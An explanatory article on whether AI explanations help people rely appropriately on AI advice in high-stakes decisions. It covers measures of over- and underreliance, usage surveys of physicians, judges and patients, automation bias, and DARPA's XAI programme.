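# Do explanations help people decide when to rely on AI in high-stakes decisions?

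## What counts as relying on AI, and what counts as an explanation?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges, lenders and recruiters all make some decisions this way. Many of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning that an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or safety. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to make an AI system's outputs understandable to people. Many hope that these methods will help people know when to follow the AI's advice by showing them why it was given.

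Suppose a doctor reading a chest X-ray thinks a pale patch in the left lung is an old scar. Her software identifies it as probable cancer and colours the patch red to mark the part of the image that counted most towards that result. The software's diagnosis is the AI's advice, and the red colouring is an explanation of it. Reliance is about whether she now changes her reading. Trust is her general opinion of the software, which she may have formed long before this patient came in.

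### Consulting, accepting and handing over

Someone had to choose to consult the AI, which means asking for its advice on this patient before seeing any. The doctor may have made that choice, or the hospital may run the software on every scan and leave her no say. Whether to accept the advice is a separate choice, which she faces now. The hospital could also hand over the decision entirely and let the software clear some scans that no doctor looks at.

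Researchers do not always distinguish accepting an AI's output from delegating to it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, count both accepting a wrong output and delegating to a system when one should not as overreliance. Most experiments measure only acceptance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this focus explicit. They assume that the person can make her own prediction and has already consulted the AI, and they find it hard to conceive of reliance without these conditions.

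The distinction matters for explanations because of timing. The red patch appears only after the software has produced a diagnosis, so it cannot help the doctor decide whether to ask for that diagnosis. At most it affects whether she asks next time. It is a local explanation, which explains why the system gave one particular output. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, including where it tends to fail, and the doctor could read it before her first patient. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by scope and by whether they come before, with or after the prediction. It also distinguishes between approving the use of a system and accepting one of its predictions, both decisions that an explanation might inform.

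### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they can observe reliance directly because it is what a person does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is his best option, or trust the adviser in general but decide that a particular tip is wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

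Trust and reliance are loosely correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation at 0.425. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

So a study that finds higher trust after adding explanations has found a change in attitude, which may be good or bad depending on the AI. More trust may help people who had been ignoring a good system, but it will hurt them if the system is worse than they believed. Trust that rises equally for right and wrong diagnoses doesn't help a doctor decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis of a particular X-ray. It may even increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

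Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure reliance on AI. From 729 search results going back to 2018, they kept the 22 studies that compared people's behaviour with the correctness of the advice. Twenty of the 22 also collected ratings of qualities such as confidence, trust and usefulness. The reviewers doubt that these ratings help much in predicting reliance, since a person can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with her.

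### The kinds of explanation that studies use

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats an explanation as an answer to a question, typically a why-question. Different methods answer different questions, and a finding about one kind of explanation may not apply to another.

Feature weights are the most common kind of explanation, and 11 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used explanations based on features. A feature is one input, such as a patient's age, and its weight is how much it raised or lowered the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted formula that holds only for similar cases. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory that divides a payout among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every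 order in which they could join. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction, so the contributions always add up to that gap. If the average patient has a predicted risk of 10% and this patient has 34%, SHAP might add 18 points for smoking and 9 for age, and subtract 3 for a normal blood test.

Saliency maps, which highlight regions of an image, apply the same idea to pixels. The doctor's red patch, for example, marks the part of the image the output was most sensitive to, but she has to work out what about that part mattered.

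Other explanations use past cases, as when the software shows the doctor three earlier X-rays that resemble this one, all from patients with confirmed cancer. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, the answer would have been "benign" if the patch had been 4 millimetres smaller, or the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned a little more. Such an explanation suits a person who wants to know what to do about a decision, and it can give a doctor a sense of how close the case was to getting a different answer.

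All of these are usually post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. They can therefore fall short on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. A model simple enough to read avoids the gap. A short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a points score that a clerk could add up by hand is its own explanation. (A simple tree that merely approximates a complicated model is not, although it looks the same on the page.)

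Language models have added another kind of explanation, the AI-written rationale, in which the model justifies its own answer in ordinary language. People need no training to read one, but this ease is also a concern. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

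McDermid and colleagues point out that XAI methods describe how a prediction came about but do not supply good reasons for believing it, so none of these kinds of explanation is a justification in the everyday sense. The red patch shows the doctor where the software's result came from, but she still has to judge whether the patch is a tumour.

A confidence score, such as "87% likely to be cancer", is information about how reliable an answer is, not why the system gave it. If the system is well calibrated, answers with that score are right 87 times in 100. Liao and colleagues prefer a broad definition of explainability that includes information about a model's data and performance. A narrower definition that excludes confidence scores is more useful for studying when to rely on AI. If people in an experiment see a heat map and a confidence score together and their decisions improve, nobody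 can tell which one helped, and the score may be much easier to provide.

### How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, as when a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer on her own rules it out because the software missed it. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Older research on automation used the similar terms misuse and disuse, and Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated both as inappropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) warns that the literature has not defined the term well.

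The main difficulty in measuring reliance is that a person can agree with the AI without relying on it. If a doctor and the software both answer "cancer", she may have reached that answer on her own. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, see the advice, and then decide again, and they count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. However, many real users see the advice at the same moment as the case, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it.

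Suppose the doctor reads 100 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer. She and the AI are both right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only she is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. Alone she scores 70, and if she always follows the AI she scores 80. With perfect reliance, she would follow the AI on the 20 scans only it gets right and keep her own answer on the 10 only she gets right, scoring 90. The table compares her hypothetical results with the advice alone and with an added explanation.

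| Who is right at first | Cases | Correct in the end, advice only | Correct in the end, advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 81 |

With advice but no explanation, she accepts the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right and she is wrong. She rejects it in the other 2, so her underreliance is 10%. She also accepts it in 6 of the 10 cases where it is wrong and she is right, so her overreliance is 60%. She gets 82 cases right with the advice, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 70 for her alone. This is called complementary performance, when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

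The explanation then leads her to accept the AI's answer in all 20 disagreements where it is right and in 9 of the 10 where it is wrong. Underreliance drops to zero, overreliance rises to 90%, and her score falls to 81. The explanation would look like a success if only acceptance were measured, because she now follows the AI in 29 of the 30 disagreements, up from 24. The loss of one scan in a hundred is small, but the score counts all errors equally. If the three scans she newly gets wrong are missed cancers and the two she newly gets right are avoided false alarms, the score understates the harm.

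Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. A more stubborn doctor might accept half the advice regardless of its quality, following 10 of the 20 correct recommendations and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. She scores 75. If an explanation simply persuades her to follow the AI every time, her score rises to 80, but she is no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. The overall rate at which people follow the AI doesn't show how well they rely on it either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the recommendations they reject.

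A score of 90 is a fair target for the doctor only if something in the scans reveals the AI's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn, from random errors, which have no pattern. If the AI's errors are purely random, the best policy is to follow whichever is better on average, the doctor or the AI, and the best possible score in the example would be 80.

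If the pattern is there to find, the doctor's loss can be split into two parts with a method from Guo and colleagues. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person ends with the AI's answer when her own was different. With advice alone, the doctor's level is 24 in 30. A perfect judge of each case who had to accept exactly 24 pieces of advice would take all 20 good ones and only 4 bad ones, and would score 86. The doctor therefore loses 4 points, from 90 to 86, by accepting too often, and another 4, from 86 to her actual 82, by accepting in the wrong cases. With the explanation she accepts 29, and even a perfect judge who accepted that many could score no more than 81, so her whole shortfall now comes from accepting too often. The two faults may need different remedies. A doctor who misjudges how good the AI is might only need its accuracy figure, while one who knows the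 figure but picks the wrong cases needs help in examining them.

Real experiments show the same pattern as the invented one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with example cases switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature weights alone, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. The margins of error were wide, from about 1% to 25% for the second effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of these explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell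 correct advice from incorrect.

Comparing such figures across studies takes care because the denominators differ. With advice alone, the doctor overrelied in 6 of the 10 cases where only she was right, or 60%. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide those 6 cases by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. An older convention counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, including the 10 cases where she already agreed with the advice. That gives 16 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 80%. By the reviewers' count, 10 of their 22 studies follow the older approach and another 10 follow Schemmer and colleagues.

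Most of this evidence also comes from people unlike the doctor, since 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay participants, mostly crowd-workers. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The tasks included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and solving mazes. Only four studies dealt with diagnosis, prescribing or predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

Reliance is even harder to measure with chatbots. A classifier returns one label, which a person accepts or rejects, whereas a language model's output may support two options, recommend neither, or contain correct facts but faulty logic. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts the model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it, which accept-or-reject measures can't be used to tell. They propose tracking how much of the output people keep, whether they check its sources, and what happens to them afterwards, which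 could take weeks to learn for advice about a treatment or a plan.

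## Why do people turn to AI for high-stakes decisions?

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health, and most physicians use AI somewhere in their work. Far fewer professionals use it to reach a diagnosis or a ruling. People often turn to AI for speed or for help they cannot get elsewhere. Explanations are less useful for those needs than for judging whether a diagnosis is right.

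### How many people use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used at least one of 17 AI applications in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% counts awareness as well as use, and includes another 9% who did not know which applications their practice offered. The most common application, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, followed by several kinds of paperwork. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, like the doctor with the chest X-ray, up from 12% in 2024.

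KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March. In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. Of all respondents, 19% had asked AI to explain a test result or diagnosis, and 16% had asked it for help deciding whether to see a doctor. About four in ten of those who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor.

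In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In a late-2025 poll reported by PBS (2026), West Health and Gallup found that about a quarter had done so in the past 30 days.

Judges are more hesitant to use AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of those who responded had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Thirty percent used AI for legal research, 4.5% (about five judges) to inform decisions and 1.8% (about two) to make them. These figures are uncertain because judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and 15 who reported using particular AI tools at work ticked "I don't use AI in my work"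 two questions later.

People who work in state courts have adopted AI faster than the courts themselves. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 judges and other court professionals. Nearly all use AI at work, mostly public chatbots such as ChatGPT, but just over 10% say their court has built AI into its operations. The sample is small, and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers.

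US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings says reported uses grew 69% from 2024, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105%, from a lower 2024 total. The second report adds that only about half of the reported uses had reached a pilot or full deployment.

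So AI directly advises on a decision in only a small part of this use, but the rest can still affect decisions. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo did not exist. A judge who based a ruling on the AI's memo would have relied heavily on AI, although a survey would count that use as legal research.

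### Accuracy, time and access

One reason people ask for advice is that they expect it to be better than their own guess. Physicians expect this of AI. When the American Medical Association asked them about ten possible effects of AI, they expected the greatest benefits in diagnostic ability and work efficiency. Patients give accuracy less weight. Only 18% of people who had used AI for health told KFF that a major reason was finding it as reliable as a health care provider, though 65% called this at least a minor reason.

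People have a general belief about how accurate an AI system is before they see any of its advice. One federal judge would like to use the AI tools in Lexis and Westlaw, two long-established legal databases, because the judge trusts them to find real cases. In one poll, 69% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it, and a single poll cannot show which explanation is right.

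Speed matters more to patients than any other reason KFF asked about. Sixty-five percent of people who used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick information or support. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan in the PBS report, asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. She apparently has a doctor to call, so she mainly gains convenience.

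Courts are chronically short of time. In Thomson Reuters' *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025), 48% of court professionals reported too little time to get their work done. Respondents to the 2026 survey expect AI to save them an average of three hours a week this year and more than nine within five years, but the survey did not measure actual savings. People who turn to AI because they are short of time also have little time to check its output. One federal judge, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at once, expects to miss invented citations in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side points them out.

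Other people use AI because they can't reach an expert. In KFF's survey, about a fifth of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and nearly as many cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, about a third cited cost. Professionals can also lack the help they need. A state judge who lost a clerk to funding problems now uses AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare cases with the law.

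For a patient without a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing. An AI that is worse than a physician could still be worth consulting, but the patient has to catch its mistakes alone. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it comes from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who use it less or not at all. The poll did not test whether they could.

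### Requirements, consistency and blame

Some people use AI because an employer or agency made the choice for them. Both the Biden and Trump administrations told US agencies to adopt AI, and Brookings reports that these directives often gave government technologists the backing they needed to experiment. But the directives applied to agencies, not to individual caseworkers, and these surveys don't show how many professionals have to use AI. The closest figures for medicine are indirect. Thirty percent of physicians want responsibility for bringing AI into their practice, while 55% want only to be consulted, which leaves the decision to someone else. Employers can also prohibit AI, as 20.4% of federal judges formally do in their chambers.

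Even a doctor who must consult an AI can usually reject its advice, and any legal duty to oversee the AI assumes that she can.

Consistency between cases is another argument for using AI, especially the simpler kinds. A fixed formula gives two defendants with identical records the same risk score, whichever judge is sitting that day. A chatbot is less consistent, since it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Even with a consistent score, similar defendants will still get different treatment if one judge overrides it often and another never does. A flaw in the formula will also recur in every case it affects. It is hard to tell how much consistency motivates people to use AI, because the American Medical Association did not include it among the ten effects it asked physicians about, and KFF did not report it among patients' reasons.

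People may also turn to AI so that they can defend a decision if others question it. An official who followed an AI's score can cite it, whereas one who overrode it and turned out to be wrong can cite only her own judgement. The evidence that this drives people towards AI is weak. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Gazit and colleagues of how managers choose between human and algorithmic advisers. The pressure of responsibility overrode the managers' logical reasoning and made their reliance less appropriate. But the researchers asked managers how they would behave rather than observing what they did.

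Physicians seem to fear that AI will expose them to blame at least as much as they hope it will protect them from it. When asked which regulatory change would make them more willing to adopt AI, 31% ranked clear liability rules first, making it the most common top choice. They also want their ordinary malpractice insurance to cover AI use. Some judges would not protect AI users from blame at all. One lets staff and lawyers get help from any source but holds them responsible for the accuracy of whatever they file.

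### Appreciation, aversion and automation bias

These reasons suggest that people weigh what AI offers them, but they also treat the same advice differently when they believe it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone then read the same advice and could revise their answer, but some believed the advice came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 70 kilograms, reads 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway. On average, people moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

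People's preference for the algorithm's estimate over another person's weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters in national security gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found what looks like the reverse. Participants chose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how each turned out. After seeing its errors, they were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People were more forgiving when a human forecaster made similar mistakes.

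Both findings can be true because the participants knew different things about the algorithms. Logg's had no feedback on whether the advice was right, so they could rely only on their general idea of algorithms, while Dietvorst's had seen a particular model make mistakes. Logg and her colleagues pointed out that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no errors often preferred the model too. The choices also differed, since Logg's participants could move an estimate part of the way towards the advice, which is easier than staking a whole bonus on one forecaster, as Dietvorst's had to.

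Whether people keep trusting AI or turn away from it may therefore depend on whether they learn of its mistakes. A radiologist gets biopsy results, so she will eventually see the software miss a cancer. She may then rely on it too little, even though it is still more accurate than she is. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash that clears up by itself may never learn that the answer was wrong, and so has little reason to lose faith in it. The kind of question also matters. Haduong and Smith cite earlier research in which people were warier of algorithms on subjective matters, such as who will get on at a speed-dating event, than on financial forecasts.

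Preferring an algorithm is different from automation bias, since a person can prefer an algorithm for good reason and still check what it produces. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) discusses the failure to check as part of misuse, and connects people's use of automation with their workload, their trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation and had to respond to certain events. Some students also had an automated aid that announced the events and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it far more often than students who had only the gauges. Psychologists call this an omission error. Many students with the aid also made commission errors, which means they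 followed its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted the aid and they knew the gauges were accurate.

If the chest X-ray software marks a harmless scar as cancer, the doctor can examine the area under the red patch and may see the mistake. But there may be no red patch to prompt a second look when the software misses a tumour. A saliency map that appears only with an alert may therefore reduce commission errors, but not omission errors.

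### When the stakes fall on the decision-maker

Haduong and Smith tested whether people become more careful with AI advice when they stand to lose something from an error. They asked 302 US crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The task is hard, and people usually get about 55% right. The researchers chose the 24 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, which meant that always following its advice would have been no better than guessing. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

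Each participant worked through eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the ordinary scheme, a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it was given within 30 seconds. One group saw no explanations, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third read a rationale from ChatGPT. The researchers had given ChatGPT the label chosen by a separate classifier and asked it to justify that label. It could have written an equally fluent case for the opposite one.

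The threat of losing money made people slower but hardly more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answers less often. This rate fell by 6% in the group without explanations and by 8% in the group that read ChatGPT's rationales. The ChatGPT group also corrected fewer of its own mistakes when the AI was right. Only the LIME group did better under the threat, correcting more of its mistakes. It still did no better than people without explanations had done under ordinary pay.

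Time pressure was more harmful. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, leaving a third of their allowed time unused, and their accuracy fell. With either kind of explanation, they became worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. One participant said they went along with the AI on the timed reviews but looked for typos and missing punctuation on the others.

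The results for money are less firm than those for time. Haduong and Smith describe the effect of payment as an observable harm in one place and as minimal in another. In their statistical models, the type of pressure predicted accuracy but neither of the two measures of reliance. Participants' trust in this particular AI adviser predicted both measures of reliance. Ten participants reported relying on the AI after it had agreed with their first few judgements, although they could not know whether those judgements were correct. Attitudes to risk predicted nothing, possibly because the two scales used to measure them disagreed. One classed 65% of the participants as risk-loving and the other classed 70% as risk-averse.

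The experiment also tested a small personal stake, not a high-stakes decision. Participants risked losing 80 cents, whereas a doctor can lose a medical licence, and in a hospital the worst harm falls on the patient. The AI was unusually poor, and rushing to agree with a good system would do less harm. Still, the participants under time pressure resemble the many people who turn to AI because they are in a hurry, and explanations did not protect them from the AI's mistakes.

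### What an explanation could change

Whether an explanation can help depends partly on why the person is using AI. Someone who wants to save time loses some of the time saved by studying explanations, and has to weigh that loss against the errors they reveal. Someone whose employer requires the software may have no choice about consulting it, so an explanation could only help them decide whether to accept each answer. The table lists what an explanation could change for each reason, and what might prevent that change.

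| Reason for using AI | What an explanation could change | What might stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | A global explanation of where the system fails could correct the expectation before use. A local one could expose a poor basis for a particular answer. | A convincing explanation can make a weak system look better than it is. |
| Saving time | It could point the person to the part of a case that most needs checking. | Reading it uses up some of the time saved, and people in a hurry may skip it. |
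| No access to an expert | It could help a patient see that a question is serious enough to need a doctor. | The patient may not know enough to judge the explanation, and the doctor may still be out of reach. |
| A requirement to use AI | It could affect whether the person accepts an answer. | The person cannot decline to consult the AI, whatever the explanation reveals. |
| Consistency between cases | It could show why two similar cases got different outputs. | If it leads some people to override the AI more than others do, decisions become less consistent. |
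| Something to point to | It gives the person reasons to put on record. | It serves this purpose equally well when the advice is wrong. |

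## What did funders and the press expect explanations to do?

Many people now consult AI even though they can see little of how it reaches an answer. Research funders once expected this to deter them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, argued in 2016 that AI systems would be of limited use until they could explain their decisions to the people working with them. European funders and many journalists later made similar arguments, but they often wanted explanations for a different purpose.

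### DARPA's two users

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited researchers to bid for a place in a four-year programme, which began in May 2017. DARPA considered explanations essential for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. Appropriate trust is a demanding goal, because an explanation that simply made people trust AI more would fail to meet it whenever the AI was wrong.

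DARPA blamed the problem partly on AI's success. Early AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, so they could print out the steps behind a conclusion. They were also expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Systems that learn from data did better, but people cannot read the internal representations they build. The older systems had not solved the problem of explanation either. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a progress report from 2019, point out that a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users the understanding they needed. (David Gunning ran the programme, and David Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it.)

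DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out items of interest from large amounts of video and other data. She decides which items to pursue and which to cite in her analysis. To do this, she has to weed out false alarms, notice when the software gets worse because the world has changed since its training, and judge whether an item supports or contradicts her hypothesis. DARPA wrote that effective explanations would greatly help with all these tasks, but cited no experiment showing that they do.

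The other user is a test operator, who tries out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how and when to use it. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers planned for, and DARPA expected operators to need explanations to judge whether the system could handle them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described a drone flying simulated missions, after which the operator gets an explanation of its behaviour in an after-action review and then decides which future tasks to delegate to it.

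Like the doctor with the chest X-ray, the analyst already has the AI's advice and must decide whether to accept it. The operator decides earlier, when he chooses whether to use the drone for a mission at all. A hospital makes a similar choice if it decides which scans, if any, the software may clear without a doctor. Once the operator sends the drone, he may have no chance to reject its individual choices.

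The operator gets an explanation of the last mission before the next one begins, so it avoids the timing problem of the doctor's red patch. But he has to generalise from it. Suppose he learns that the drone avoided power lines by recognising their pylons. He can apply this to flying in fog only if he realises that fog would hide the pylons. DARPA wanted explanations to help in unfamiliar conditions like fog, where past behaviour is least informative.

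### The questions users would ask

One of Gunning's diagrams shows a user with six questions about an opaque system. It also shows the user DARPA hoped for, who has an answer to each question, such as "I know when to trust you". The table lists each question with the kind of explanation that might answer it and the decision the answer could inform.

| Question in DARPA's diagram | What might answer it | Decision it could inform |
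|---|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | A local explanation, such as a saliency map | Whether to accept this output |
| "Why not something else?" | A counterfactual explanation | Whether to accept this output |
| "When do you succeed?" | A global explanation of the system's strengths, or test results for each type of case | Whether to use the system, and for what |
| "When do you fail?" | A global explanation of its weaknesses, or test results for each type of case | Whether to use the system, and which outputs to check |
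| "When can I trust you?" | An account of where the system fails, and a way to recognise such cases | Whether to use the system, and whether to accept this output |
| "How do I correct an error?" | An account of what caused the error | How to change the system |

The question "When can I trust you?" matters most for reliance, and answering the two why-questions does not answer it. A user can learn why the software gave an output without learning how often outputs given for that kind of reason are right.

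Another diagram, in Gunning and Aha's report, shows how easily an explanation of a system's answer can replace information about whether to believe it. Today's system labels a photograph as a cat, with a probability of 0.93. Tomorrow's system gives the same label, but instead of the probability it lists fur, whiskers and claws and points to a feature in the picture. Foxes also have fur, whiskers and claws, so that list doesn't rule out a mistake. The diagram is only an illustration, but its user no longer sees the one figure that bore directly on whether to believe the label.

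DARPA did want answers to the other questions, and it ranked the abilities it hoped for by difficulty. Explaining individual decisions was the most basic, explaining a model's overall strengths and weaknesses was more advanced, and helping users find and correct its mistakes was the hardest. DARPA thought correcting mistakes was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time. So the test operator, who needed to know what the system was good at before sending it anywhere, depended on a harder kind of explanation than the analyst did.

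### The assumed cost in accuracy

DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning charted more than a dozen techniques along this trade-off. He marked the explainability scale "notional", so the positions are illustrative rather than measured.

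If the assumption is right, making software explainable reduces its accuracy. Suppose the chest X-ray software diagnoses 80 scans in 100 correctly, and a version that can explain itself diagnoses only 76 correctly. A doctor who follows the second version gets four more scans per 100 wrong, so its explanations help her overall only if they prevent more than four errors.

DARPA suggested three ways to reduce this drawback. Researchers could alter deep networks to learn features people recognise, or train a second network to produce explanations. They could improve models that people can read directly, such as lists of rules. Or they could leave the model alone and approximate it with a simpler one, as LIME does.

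Explaining a model without changing it preserves its accuracy, but the explanation may not reflect how the model works. DARPA even raised the possibility of using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide deck by Turek, the programme's later head, reported a case in which explanation made a model more accurate. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a method developed for explaining image classifiers to check whether a classifier was using the right parts of a picture. The check could overturn the classifier's first answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. But the computer made these corrections itself, and a person shown the same evidence might not have noticed the mistakes.

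### How DARPA planned to measure success

Gunning proposed several measures of whether an explanation worked. Users would rate its clarity and usefulness. Evaluators would test users' mental models, or their understanding of how the system works, for example by asking them to predict what it would do next. They would also check whether the explanation improved users' decisions and whether it led to "appropriate future use and trust". Helping users identify and correct errors counted as extra credit.

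Ratings of clarity and usefulness have the same weakness as trust questionnaires. A user's decisions are better evidence, although overreliance can rise without showing up in an overall score. The phrase "appropriate future use" covers the test operator's choice, but Gunning did not say how to calculate what was appropriate. DARPA admitted that measuring how effective explanations are was itself a research problem, and asked bidders to propose their own methods for the first phase.

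Gunning and Aha describe four planned test conditions: a system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with only partial explanations, and a conventional system that cannot explain itself. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the first with the conventional system shows whether the explainable system is worth using overall, given any loss of accuracy. Gunning and Aha also insisted on experiments with people, because a computer cannot measure how much an explanation helps its user.

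Eleven teams built explainable systems. Eight worked on the analyst's problem and six on the operator's, including three that worked on both. Gunning had told bidders to expect between $800,000 and $2 million per team each year, so eleven teams would cost about $9 million to $22 million a year.

A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It proposed that an explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects how well she does the task, and that these experiences together shape her trust. It allowed that performance could fall as well as rise, and that the resulting trust could be inappropriate.

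### What DARPA said it found

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them (85%) did an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The unsupervised participants' situation was much like that of the crowdworkers in other research on reliance, and quite unlike that of an analyst at work.

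Turek's first conclusion was that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions, which is a finding about users' attitudes rather than their reliance on AI.

Turek also concluded that explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough for an explanation to help. His wording is nearly circular, and a hospital couldn't use it to tell whether its own task is difficult enough. The underlying idea is reasonable, because a user who can already answer correctly has nothing to gain. But Turek also reported that the effort of interpreting an explanation could itself make performance worse. Together, these findings limit useful explanations to a fairly narrow range of cases, in which the task is hard and the explanation is easy to interpret.

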